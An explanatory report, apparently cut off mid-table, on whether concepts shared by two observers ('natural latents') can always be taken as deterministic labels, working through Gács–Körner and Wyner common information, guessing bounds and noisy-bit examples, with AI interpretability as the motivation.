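# Can concepts shared by two AI systems always be computed deterministically?

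## What it means for two observers to share a concept

Common information is the part of two correlated observations that both observers share. Information theorists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly for coding and cryptography. AI alignment researchers now study the same subject under the name "natural latents", which *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses for concepts that one agent can always translate into another's terms. Both lines of work start from two observers and a joint probability distribution.

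The forum post *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* imagines Alice and Bob watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, each seeing only their own feed. Suppose an elephant stands in the room, and Alice sees its head while Bob sees its tail. Each writes down a label for what is there. If their labels always match, whatever the room contains, then the label can be computed from either feed alone, and it is the concept they share. But when the picture is dim or the animal is half hidden, the labels will sometimes differ. The shared concept might then be better described as a partly random variable that both feeds give evidence about but neither determines. Perhaps, though, this randomness is never necessary, and a definite label that Alice and Bob can each compute alone could always replace it with little loss.

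### Uncertainty in bits

Alice sees X and Bob sees Y, two random variables with a known joint distribution. In a simple example, the room holds either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Each observer's feed shows without error which animal it is. Each feed also has a speck of noise in one corner half the time, independent of the animal and of the speck in the other feed. So X has four equally likely values (cat or dog, with or without a speck), and so does Y.

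The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures in bits how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Alice's feed, with four equally likely values, has 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X left after learning Y. Bob's feed reveals the animal on Alice's screen but not her speck, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit.

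Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much seeing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other. In the small room it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. For independent variables it is zero.

X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) measures any remaining dependence, again in bits. The animal accounts for all of the dependence between Alice's and Bob's feeds. Once the animal is known, the only unknown left in Alice's feed is her speck, and Bob's feed provides no information about it, so I(X;Y|animal) = 0.

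### Latents and their errors

In statistics, a latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the data but that is not part of the data. The definition here is broader. An earlier forum post, also titled *Natural Latents* like the 2025 paper, defines a latent Λ only by its probabilities given the observations, P(Λ|X,Y). Any rule for drawing a value of Λ once X and Y are known therefore counts. The definition is this general because two agents may predict the same observations with very different models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a string of numbers that Alice models as rolls of one biased die and Bob models with a large neural network. Both the die's bias and a pattern of activations inside the network are latents.

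Most latents are useless as shared concepts. A useful one has to satisfy two conditions, which pull against each other.

A shared concept, treated as a latent variable Λ, should explain why two observations X and Y agree. The mediation error, I(X;Y|Λ), is the dependence between X and Y that Λ leaves unexplained. It should also be possible to estimate Λ from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can tell from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. Their standard example of a latent that meets both conditions is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent.

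Two measures describe how far a latent is from being available to either observer, and the answer to this report's question depends on the gap between the two measures.

The stochastic redundancy errors, I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y), measure how much information each observation adds about the latent Λ once the other is known. If Alice has seen her feed X, and Bob's feed Y would give her no more information about Λ, then I(Λ;Y|X) is zero, even if she is still unsure of the value of Λ.

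The deterministic redundancy errors are H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y), where Γ usually denotes a latent meant to be definite. They measure how uncertain the latent's value remains after seeing only X or only Y. Requiring these errors to be small is the stricter condition, since Alice must be able to name the value from her observation alone.

An identity ties the two together:

H(Λ|X) = I(Λ;Y|X) + H(Λ|X,Y).

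The last term is the uncertainty about Λ that would remain even if Alice and Bob pooled their feeds. It comes from the latent's own randomness, which can't be recovered from the data. Of the two errors, only the deterministic one includes it.

A latent is a stochastic natural latent if its mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors are small. It is a deterministic natural latent if its mediation error and both deterministic redundancy errors are small. By the identity, every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. A latent's total stochastic or deterministic error is its mediation error plus its two redundancy errors of that kind.

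Four latents for the room with the cat or the dog show how the errors vary. All figures are in bits, and each pair lists the error for Alice's observation, then Bob's.

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The animal and a separate coin flip | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
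| The whole of Alice's feed | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The constant label is perfectly available to both observers but explains none of the dependence between their feeds. Alice's whole feed explains all of it, but includes a speck that Bob cannot see. In the row with the coin, someone flips a fair coin in another building and appends the result to the name of the animal. This pair of name and result still explains all the dependence between the feeds, and Bob's feed still adds nothing to what Alice knows about the pair, so it is a perfect stochastic natural latent. However, neither observer can determine its value, because neither can see the coin. A June 2024 addendum to *Natural Latents* gives a similar example, in which the latent consists of a coin's bias and the amount of rain that will fall in Honolulu on a given day in 2033.

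In these cases we can discard the coin (or the rain). Something similar always works when the sharing is exact. In other cases the randomness is not a separate part that we can drop. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a forum post of August 2025, described a bathroom in which the temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror gives you almost no more information about your skin. If you know whether the mirror is foggy, your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature. But you cannot work out the temperature from either. The natural replacement is a coarser label for whether the temperature is on the foggy side or the clear side. As another commenter pointed out, this only works if mirror and skin change over at about the same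 temperature. If they do not, Alice would pick a different label from the mirror than Bob would from the skin, and it is no longer clear that the temperature was much of a shared concept.

### Three measures of what is shared

Information theorists were measuring what X and Y have in common long before anyone spoke of natural latents. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) introduces the problem with two sets of images, one of aeroplanes against a blue sky and one of unicorns against the same sky. Intuitively, the common information is the number of bits needed to describe the sky. This intuition can be made precise for arbitrary X and Y in more than one way.

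The Gács–Körner common information K (1973) is the entropy of the largest variable that two observers can each compute exactly from their own observations, X and Y. The mutual information I(X;Y), written I, is the amount by which one observation reduces uncertainty about the other, whether or not any single variable carries that amount. The Wyner common information C (1975) is the least information I(Λ;X,Y) that a latent variable Λ can carry about the pair while making X and Y exactly independent given Λ.

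For every pair of observations,

K ≤ I ≤ C.

In the example of the room with the cat or the dog, all three quantities equal 1 bit, the bit that identifies the animal, but they usually differ. K is the size of the largest label for which the deterministic redundancy errors are exactly zero. C is the size of the smallest explanation for which the mediation error is exactly zero. A deterministic natural latent with no error would have to fit both descriptions, which is why the gap between K and C matters so much to this report's question.

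Yu and Tan also use the maximal correlation, the highest correlation possible between a function of X and a function of Y. It is 1 in the small room, because Alice and Bob can both report the animal, and 0 when the observations are independent.

### What "nearly determined" buys

The connection between a deterministic redundancy error of, say, 0.1 bits and two people writing down the same word is not obvious. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a forum post from July 2024, leaves it open. The post uses "approximately determined" to mean that the conditional entropy is close to zero, and a footnote adds that this may or may not imply that some function of X equals the label with high probability.

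The implication holds, by a result much older than the post. Suppose Alice looks at X and guesses the most probable value of Γ. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that her guess is wrong with probability at most H(Γ|X)/2. ("Equivocation" is an older word for conditional entropy.) This halved an earlier bound by Alfréd Rényi.

The argument is short when Γ has two values. Alice's observation leaves them with probabilities p and 1 − p, and her best guess is wrong with the smaller of these probabilities. As p goes from 0 to ½, the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit along a curve that bulges upwards, so it never falls below the straight line 2p. Half the entropy is therefore at least p, her chance of error. By symmetry, half the entropy is also at least her chance of error when p is above ½. For more values, Hellman and Raviv use induction,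 merging two values into one and then splitting them again. Averaging over everything Alice might see gives the bound.

Bob's guess from Y is likewise wrong with probability at most H(Γ|Y)/2. Alice and Bob can only disagree if at least one of them is wrong, so

P(they disagree) ≤ ½ [H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y)].

With deterministic redundancy errors of 0.1 bits each, they write down the same label at least 90% of the time.

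An example from Wentworth and Lorell can be used to check how tight the bound is. A coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000, and the label is the median of the first batch, in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines the label completely. Given only the second batch, the label's remaining entropy is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bound then implies that the chance of the two batches having different majorities is at most 2.9%. A normal approximation gives an actual chance of about 1.8%.

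The observers may agree on the winner of the batch, but this label is a very coarse summary of what the two batches have in common. By the same approximation, the batches' mutual information is about 3.9 bits. The label accounts for less than one of those bits, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. Conditioning on the coin's exact bias makes the batches fully independent, but 1,000 flips are too few to determine the bias to six decimal places. Any definite label for this coin has to be finer than the winner and coarser than the exact bias. Dropping a digit of the bias makes the label easier to recover but leaves slightly more dependence between the batches unexplained.

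The guessing bound is weak when a label has many possible values. If an observation leaves M values equally likely, the bound is ½ log₂ M, as *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* notes. For M of 4 or more, this is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The weakness matters little here because the entropies of interest are small. Low conditional entropy is also a stronger requirement than frequent agreement, so a label can be easy to guess without meeting it. Suppose a label, unrelated to the data, has one fixed value 99% of the time and is otherwise a random string of 100 bits. A constant guess is right 99% of the time, but the label's entropy is about 1.08 bits.

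### Where the question came from

Wentworth and Lorell are interested in translation between minds. A person and a neural network can make the same predictions even if their internal variables don't correspond, so a researcher looking for a human concept inside the network needs to know when the network is guaranteed to contain a counterpart. Natural latents were meant to provide such guarantees. Early versions used the stochastic definition because it was more general and seemed more likely to fit real cases. But it was awkward to work with, because two stochastic natural latents can each contain their own irrelevant noise, so that neither is a function of the other. In the preface to the forum version of their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell recall that an earlier draft built on stochastic latents had an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout.

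The problem would disappear if stochastic natural latents were no more general than deterministic ones. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists to within roughly the same error. An error two or three times as large would have been acceptable.

### Three different questions

It is easy to run this problem together with two of its neighbours.

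An exact shared function is a label that Alice and Bob both compute and never disagree on. A label on which they disagree for even one frame in a million does not qualify. Whether a non-constant function of this kind exists depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, and one exists if and only if K is greater than zero.

The bounty question was whether a nearly shared definite label can always do as well, up to a fixed factor, as the best randomized concept. More precisely, is there a single number c such that, for every joint distribution and every latent Λ, some deterministic Γ has a total error of at most c times the total stochastic error of Λ? *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that there is. This bound is relative, so it does not guarantee that either error is small. Two simple labels are always available as baselines.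 A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), and a copy of Alice's whole observation has a total error of H(X|Y). If no randomized concept does much better than these, a definite label that satisfies the bound may not be worth calling a concept.

No theorem about distributions can establish whether trained systems find such a label. Even if a good label exists, two separately trained networks may represent something else, or represent the label in a form that nobody can read. Wentworth and Lorell say that this question was not the main focus of their paper, and they offer only an intuition about it. They expect that a system that has to predict one part of its input from another through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest variable sufficient for the prediction. A natural latent, where one exists, is that variable. The reasoning is plausible, but it concerns what training rewards,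 and only examining actual networks can show whether it holds.

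## When the shared part is exact

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives an example in which two perception systems from different manufacturers watch the same road junction. Both systems label every passing object, but they use different sets of labels. Where System A outputs "car", System B outputs "sedan" or "SUV". A third system receives only these labels and has to translate both sets into a common one, so that the two translations of an object always match. The most detailed common set is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. No shared label can separate sedans from SUVs, because System A labels both as "car".

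The shared concept here is a deterministic function of each system's output. Finding it requires only a list of the pairs of labels that can occur together.

### The graph of possible pairs

Suppose X and Y each have finitely many values. We can draw one dot for each value x that Alice might see and another for each value y that Bob might see, with a line between x and y whenever the pair can occur (P(x,y) > 0). The dots form one or more connected components, where two dots are in the same component if a path of lines connects them.

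Suppose Alice computes a label f(X), Bob computes a label g(Y), and the two always match. If a line joins x and y, then f(x) = g(y), since otherwise the labels would differ whenever that pair came up. If another line joins y and x′, then f(x′) = g(y) = f(x), so Alice must give x and x′ the same label, even if she can easily tell them apart. Repeating this step along a path shows that the label is constant on the whole component.

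Conversely, Alice can always look up which component contains her x, and Bob can do the same for his y. They always agree because every possible pair (x, y) lies inside a single component. Let J be the label of that component. Any other label that both can compute is a function of J, so no other label has higher entropy, and K = H(J).

A small table from dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the manual of a Python package for information theory, has three components:

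| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

If Alice sees a 0, she knows that Bob sees a 0 or a 1 but not which, so they have to merge 0 and 1. The components have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which gives K = 1.5 bits.

K depends only on where the zeros are. Suppose we change the four entries in the top left corner to 3/16 and 1/16 in the first row and 1/16 and 3/16 in the second. When Alice's value is 0, Bob's is now three times as likely to be 0 as 1. The mutual information rises from 1.5 to about 1.59 bits, but K stays at 1.5. But a single new pair, however rare, can join two components and erase the distinction between them.

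A graph can also be connected when both observers see without error. Karakasis and Saad give a case equivalent to tossing three fair coins, where Alice learns only whether the first and second both landed heads, and Bob learns only whether the first and third did. All four combinations of yes and no can occur, so the graph is connected and K = 0. The first coin accounts for all the dependence between their answers (about 0.07 bits), but if Alice gets a "no", she can't tell whether that coin landed heads or tails.

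### Two strings with the same beginning

A commenter on Alfred and Jeremy's forum post *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* proposed an example in which all three measures of common information are easy to compute. X and Y are strings of 2k random bits. Their first k bits are identical, and the rest are independent. When k = 1, this is the example of the room with the cat or the dog, where the second bit is the speck.

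In the graph, a line joins two strings exactly when their first k bits agree. The graph has 2ᵏ equally likely components, one for each possible value of those k bits. J is the first k bits, so K = k.

Alice's string has an entropy of 2k bits. Seeing Bob's string reveals the first half of hers and leaves the other k bits unknown, so I = 2k − k = k.

The strings are independent given the first k bits, which carry k bits of information about them, so C is at most k. C is also at least I, which is k, so C = k.

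The commenter offered the example as an objection to a bound that Alfred and Jeremy hoped to prove. Under this bound, even the best stochastic latent would have an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). That minimum is the total error of the best simple baseline, which is either a constant or a copy of one observation. For the two strings, all three quantities are k bits, but the first k bits form a natural latent with no error, so no such fraction can exist.

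### Long sequences do not help

Where K is zero or small, one might hope that Alice and Bob could do better with more data. They would wait for a long sequence of independent pairs and extract a label from all of it, accepting a tiny chance of disagreement. Engineers use a similar approach to send messages almost without error over noisy channels, by coding over long blocks.

Gács and Körner proved in 1973 that this fails, in "Common information is far less than mutual information." However long the sequence, Alice and Bob can extract at most K bits per pair. They reach this rate, without ever disagreeing, by writing down J for each pair in turn.

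How much disagreement the limit allows depends on how the rate is defined, as Yu and Tan explain. Gács and Körner measured the rate by the number of different labels, and their coding requirement kept the labels close to equally likely. In that form, the limit holds for any fixed probability of disagreement below 1. A later version by Csiszár and Narayan uses the label's entropy instead, and requires the probability of disagreement to shrink towards zero. To see why, suppose the observers may disagree 1% of the time. Alice could write "nothing" 99% of the time and copy out her entire sequence the rest of the time, while Bob always writes "nothing". Her label would have about 1% of the entropy of her sequence, although Bob's label would carry none of that information.

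The original proof relied on deep theorems about ergodic processes. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) gives a much shorter one, using the same three errors that define a stochastic natural latent. Suppose that Alice and Bob could extract R bits per pair from n pairs, with deterministic redundancy errors below some small ε bits per pair. Their label, treated as a latent for the two sequences, would have stochastic redundancy errors below nε and a mediation error of about n(I − R). Csirmaz shows that for any latent of n independent pairs, there is a latent of a single pair whose three errors are each at most 1/n of the corresponding error. Letting ε go to zero then gives a latent for one pair with stochastic redundancy errors of exactly zero and a mediation error of at most I − R.

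This single-pair latent may be random, even though the label for the long sequences was definite. So the proof reduces to determining how much information a random latent can convey when its stochastic redundancy errors are exactly zero.

### The double Markov property

When both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, every pair that can occur satisfies

P(Λ|x) = P(Λ|x,y) = P(Λ|y).

Alice and Bob may both be unsure of Λ, but they assign it the same probabilities. Each dot in the graph has a probability distribution for Λ given that dot's value. Any two dots joined by a line have the same distribution, so all the dots in a component do too. This is the same argument as the earlier walk along the lines, with probability distributions in place of labels.

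It follows that X and Y provide no information about Λ beyond what J provides. In symbols, I(Λ;X,Y|J) = 0, and

I(Λ;X,Y) = I(Λ;J) ≤ H(J) = K.

Information theorists call this the double Markov property, after problem 16.25 in Csiszár and Körner's textbook. A proof appears in a 1974 manuscript, published as Ahlswede and Körner (2006), *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*. Statisticians and algebraists found the same condition on the graph independently, according to Boege (2025), *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*. They wanted to know when Λ must be independent of X and Y together if it is independent of X given Y and of Y given X. This holds whenever the graph is connected, because J is then constant, so the only latents with zero stochastic redundancy errors are pure noise.

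The property also completes Csirmaz's proof. When the stochastic redundancy errors are zero, the mediation error equals I − I(Λ;X,Y), which is at least I − K. The latent that Csirmaz constructs has a mediation error of at most I − R, so R cannot exceed K.

Kleinman and colleagues have proposed a randomized version of K that a neural network can estimate. As Karakasis and Saad describe it, the two observers no longer have to compute the same label, only assign the same probabilities to a latent variable, which is chosen to maximize the information it carries about either observation. If the observations have finitely many values and the probabilities must match exactly, the graph argument still applies and the maximum is again K, so randomness can help only if the match is allowed to be approximate.

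### From an exact stochastic latent to an exact deterministic one

Suppose now that Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent, with a mediation error of zero as well as zero stochastic redundancy errors. Then

C ≤ I(Λ;X,Y) ≤ K ≤ I ≤ C.

The first inequality holds by the definition of C, since X and Y are independent given Λ. The second follows from the double Markov property, and the last two are the usual ordering of the three measures. Since the chain begins and ends with C, all its terms are equal.

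The component label J is then an exact deterministic natural latent. Both observers can compute it, so its deterministic redundancy errors are zero. And because J is a function of X,

I(X;Y) = H(J) + I(X;Y|J),

so K = I leaves nothing for the mediation error I(X;Y|J). The argument also runs backwards. If K = I, then J has no errors of any kind, and an exact deterministic latent is always an exact stochastic one. An exact natural latent of either kind therefore exists precisely when K = I = C. Ahlswede and Körner proved, and found "somewhat surprising", that C = I alone already forces K = I.

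The random part of Λ is unnecessary. The observations are independent given Λ, and J can be computed from either one, so J is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ must determine J. By the double Markov property, whatever else Λ contains is unrelated to X and Y once J is known, though its distribution may depend on J. The same reasoning shows that every exact deterministic natural latent is J with its values relabeled. Labels on which the observers only nearly agree are not unique in this way. For example, if two bits almost always match, either can serve as the label.

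K = I = C requires X and Y to be independent within each component of the table. The original four-by-four table meets this condition because its top left corner is uniform. In the altered table, about 0.09 bits of dependence remain once J is known, so the condition fails. Karakasis and Saad report an equivalent description that Wyner credited to M. Kaplan: X splits into a shared part V and a private part, Y splits into the same V and its own private part, and the two private parts are independent given V.

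Under these conditions, an old dispute over terminology no longer matters. Wyner thought C was the right notion of common information, partly because K depends only on which probabilities are zero. Ahlswede and Körner replied that nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information, as C usually does. They concluded that it was meaningless to ask which notion was right, since the answer depends on how one connects the encoders and decoders.

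When the condition fails, a latent cannot come arbitrarily close to zero error either. For a fixed distribution with finitely many values, Csirmaz uses the fact that the set of achievable error triples is closed. Either some latent reaches zero on all three errors or the total stochastic error has a positive minimum. An inequality due to Makarychev and colleagues gives an explicit floor. For any two further variables U and V, the total stochastic error of every latent is at least

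I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|U) − I(X;Y|V) − I(U;V).

The expression is zero when U = X and V = Y. Csirmaz then has U and V each merge two of their values with a small probability. If X and Y are still dependent inside some component, a suitable choice of values makes the expression positive.

The least total stochastic error and the least total deterministic error are thus zero for exactly the same distributions. This does not limit how far apart they can be when both are positive. Nothing proved so far rules out a distribution whose least total error is a millionth of a bit with stochastic latents and a tenth of a bit with deterministic ones.

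An exact natural latent may also carry no information. If X and Y are independent, as with two cameras in unrelated buildings, then K = I = C = 0 and a constant is an exact natural latent. At the road junction, a translation that turns every label into "object" would never produce a disagreement. Random latents can be just as empty. In one of Boege's examples, Alice and Bob both see the result of one coin flip, and Λ is the result of a second, independent flip. Its stochastic redundancy errors are zero, but it conveys none of the one bit they share. A latent with zero redundancy errors can convey at most K bits and may convey none. When X and Y are dependent, requiring zero mediation error rules out empty latents. If the graph is connected, the constant is the only label on which Alice and Bob always agree, so no such label explains any of the dependence.

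## When one observer sees a noisy copy

Suppose the animal in a room is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice's camera shows clearly which it is, but Bob's is out of focus, so he mistakes one for the other with probability q. Alice's observation X is then a fair bit, and Bob's observation Y is the same bit, flipped with probability q. Information theorists call this pair a doubly symmetric binary source.

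When q = 0, only the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) are possible, so the graph of possible pairs has two components and K is 1 bit. When 0 < q < 1, the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) can also occur. They connect the graph, so K drops to 0. The mutual information I, by contrast, changes continuously with q. Once Alice's bit is known, the uncertainty about Bob's is h(q), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, so I = 1 − h(q).

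| Chance of a flip, q | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Wyner's hidden bit

The table's last column, C, is the size of the smallest latent with zero mediation error. A copy of X, which carries 1 bit, has zero mediation error, but Wyner found a smaller latent that does too.

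Let W be a fair bit that neither observer sees. Make X by flipping W with probability a, and make Y by flipping W with the same probability, independently. X and Y then differ when exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to q gives

a = ½ (1 − √(1 − 2q)).

The pair (X,Y) now has exactly the right joint distribution, and X and Y are independent given W. For q = 0.1, a is about 0.053.

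The two observations have a joint entropy of 1 + h(q). Given W, all that remains is the two independent flips, with entropy 2h(a). So

I(W;X,Y) = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a),

which is 0.873 bits at q = 0.1. Wyner proved that no latent with zero mediation error carries less, so this is C.

Nothing in the room has to correspond to W. A rule for drawing its value from X and Y is enough. At q = 0.1, W takes the common value of X and Y 99.7% of the time when they agree, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they differ. Even someone with both feeds would still have 0.127 bits of uncertainty about W, so the best exact explanation of a noisy bit contains randomness that nobody can recover.

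### How often two definite labels can match

Alice and Bob could instead accept occasional disagreement and look for a definite label that matches as often as possible. Each could report their own bit, and the reports would match with probability 1 − q. They might hope to do better with long sequences of independent pairs (X₁,Y₁), (X₂,Y₂) and so on, for instance by each taking a majority vote over their own sequence.

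Hans Witsenhausen used the maximal correlation to show in 1975 that this cannot work. The maximal correlation is the highest possible average product of a function of X and a function of Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For a fair bit, each function must be +1 for one value and −1 for the other. The two functions have the same sign with probability 1 − q and opposite signs with probability q, so the maximal correlation of the noisy bit is 1 − 2q for q up to ½. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (Kamath and Anantharam, 2015) explains that the maximal correlation equals 1 exactly when K is positive, and that it stays the same however many independent copies of the pair the observers collect.

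The second fact has a short proof for noisy bits. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, any function of Alice's n bits is a weighted sum of products of some of the bits, such as X₂ or X₁X₄X₇. A product of s of her bits has correlation (1 − 2q)ˢ with the same product of Bob's bits and zero correlation with any other product of his bits. A function with mean zero has no constant term, so each of its products has s ≥ 1 and a correlation of at most 1 − 2q with the same product of Bob's bits. The correlation between Alice's function and Bob's therefore cannot exceed 1 − 2q.

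Suppose Alice and Bob each compute a yes/no label that is "yes" half the time. If the labels match with probability p, their correlation is 2p − 1. The correlation is at most 1 − 2q, so p is at most 1 − q. They reach this limit by each using the same single bit as the label.

The same argument works when only Alice's label is balanced, so Bob's best guess at her label is wrong at least a fraction q of the time. By Hellman and Raviv's guessing bound, the label's deterministic redundancy error on Bob's side is then at least 2q. At 10% noise this is 0.2 bits, and more data will not reduce it. If the label doesn't have to be balanced, Alice and Bob can easily agree. For example, if the label is "yes" only when an observer's first ten bits are all 1, they will match more than 99.8% of the time, because both nearly always write "no".

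For other kinds of data, the observers may not be able to reach the corresponding upper limit on agreement, (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the maximal correlation. Witsenhausen also gave a lower bound on the best achievable agreement, which *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016) restates. Given enough samples of any pair, the observers can produce balanced labels that match with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. When ρ = 0.8, the value for a bit with 10% noise, this guarantees 79.5% agreement, while the upper limit is 90%.

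Labels with more values match less often. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, asked how often Alice and Bob can match on k fair bits without communicating. Their practical example was a chip that derives its identification number from small irregularities in its circuits, where noise makes each reading slightly different. The one-bit result limits the expected number of matching bits to (1 − q)k, but it leaves open whether Alice and Bob could make the errors occur together, so that all k bits match with probability 1 − q.

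They cannot. For any set of strings with probability p, the chance that Alice's and Bob's strings both fall in the set is at most p raised to the power 1/(1 − q), by a result known as the hypercontractive inequality. Each of the 2ᵏ possible labels has probability 2⁻ᵏ. If both observers use the same rule, adding up the bounds gives

P(they match on all k bits) ≤ 2^(−kq/(1−q)),

and a further step extends this to two different rules. At 10% noise, the bound for ten bits is 46%. Copying ten bits succeeds 35% of the time.

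For long labels, a strategy from Bogdanov and Mossel can beat copying. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a random set of 2ᵏ codewords, arranged so that each is equally likely to be chosen. Each then writes down the index of the codeword closest to their own string. For large k, their chance of a match is within a modest factor of the upper bound. At 10% noise, however, the guaranteed chance exceeds that of copying only for labels longer than about 260 bits, when a match has around a one in a trillion chance.

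### The sum rule

These limits apply to definite labels. Randomized latents have a limit of their own, which follows from the chain rule for mutual information. The chain rule lets us split the information that two variables carry about a third into what the first provides and what the second then adds. Applied to what X and Y reveal about Λ, it gives

I(Λ;X,Y) = I(Λ;Y) + I(Λ;X|Y).

We can also split what Λ and X reveal about Y, and do so in either order:

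I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

Solving the two equations for the stochastic redundancy errors and adding them, the term I(Λ;Y) cancels:

I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ).

For every latent and every joint distribution, the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries beyond I, plus the dependence it leaves unexplained.

When the mediation error is zero, the last term vanishes. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2013) prove this case in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank*, a study of matrix factorization. An exact mediator carries at least C bits, so its redundancy errors total at least C − I. At q = 0.1 this bound is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. Wyner's bit attains it, with an error of 0.171 bits for each observer. A copy of X is also an exact mediator, with an error of 0.469 bits for Bob and zero for Alice.

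How much the hidden bit reduces the redundancy error depends on the kind of noise. Yu and Tan also treat the case where Bob sees a blank with probability p and Alice's bit otherwise. The mutual information I is then 1 − p. If p is at most ½, C is a full bit, so C − I = p. A copy of Alice's bit has exactly this redundancy error, and no hidden variable can lower it without leaving some dependence unexplained.

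### The region of tension

Every latent has three stochastic errors, which we can plot as a point in three dimensions. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) does this for a problem in cryptography. Two parties want to draw correlated random outputs, but neither should learn more about the other's output than their own output reveals. They start with correlated data from a different distribution, and they want to know how many outputs each piece of data can yield.

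The region of tension is the set of all points (I(Λ;Y|X), I(Λ;X|Y), I(X;Y|Λ)) that some latent achieves, plus every point at least as large as one of them in every coordinate. A secure protocol can only extend the region towards the origin, so comparing the region of the data with that of the desired outputs gives an upper bound on the rate.

For the noisy bit, three simple latents give the points where the region meets the axes. A copy of Y gives h(q) on the first axis, a copy of X gives h(q) on the second, and a constant gives 1 − h(q) on the third.

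A small change in the joint distribution changes the region only slightly, but it can change K a lot. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran illustrate this with a table equivalent to the room with the specks, altered so that the two feeds show different animals with a small probability. When that probability is 5%, K is 0 instead of 1 bit, but latents with zero mediation error can still have nearly any combination of redundancy errors. Wyner's bit has a redundancy error of 0.11 for each observer.

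The region is also convex, because we can choose between two latents with a coin flip and include the result of the flip in the new latent. Each stochastic error of the new latent is then the average of the corresponding errors of the two original latents, so its total error is at least the smaller of their totals. Randomness can therefore reduce the total error only if the new latent mixes latents without recording which one was used.

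The redundancy errors also measure how much help two observers need to agree on a string. Suppose Alice has a long sequence of X values, Bob has the matching Y values, and a helper who sees both sequences sends each of them a short message. Alice and Bob must then write down the same string with probability close to 1. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran prove that, for any latent Λ, about I(Λ;Y|X) bits per pair to Alice and I(Λ;X|Y) bits per pair to Bob are enough for a string that leaves about I(X;Y|Λ) bits per pair of the sequences' mutual information unexplained. With Wyner's bit at 10% noise, 0.171 bits per pair to each observer are enough for a string that explains essentially all of it.

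The helper's messages are definite functions of the two sequences, and so is that string. Without the messages, Alice's remaining uncertainty about the string is at most the number of bits the helper would have sent her, and the same goes for Bob, apart from a small allowance for mismatches. So for long enough sequences, some definite label has deterministic errors per pair as close as we like to the stochastic errors of the best randomized latent, and private randomness has almost no advantage in this setting. But the total error grows with the length of the sequence, and Alice and Bob still cannot agree on such a string without a helper.

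### Where a randomized latent wins

Randomness can make a large difference with a single pair. The clearest case is q near 0.11, where h(q) = ½. I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) are then both half a bit, so the two baselines, a constant and a copy of X, each have a total error of 0.5.

One example is a latent that takes the common value of X and Y 95% of the time when they agree, and is a coin flip when they differ. Figures in the table are in bits and rounded, and each pair lists Alice's side, then Bob's.

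| Latent at q = 0.11 | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Total stochastic error | Total deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 | 0 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
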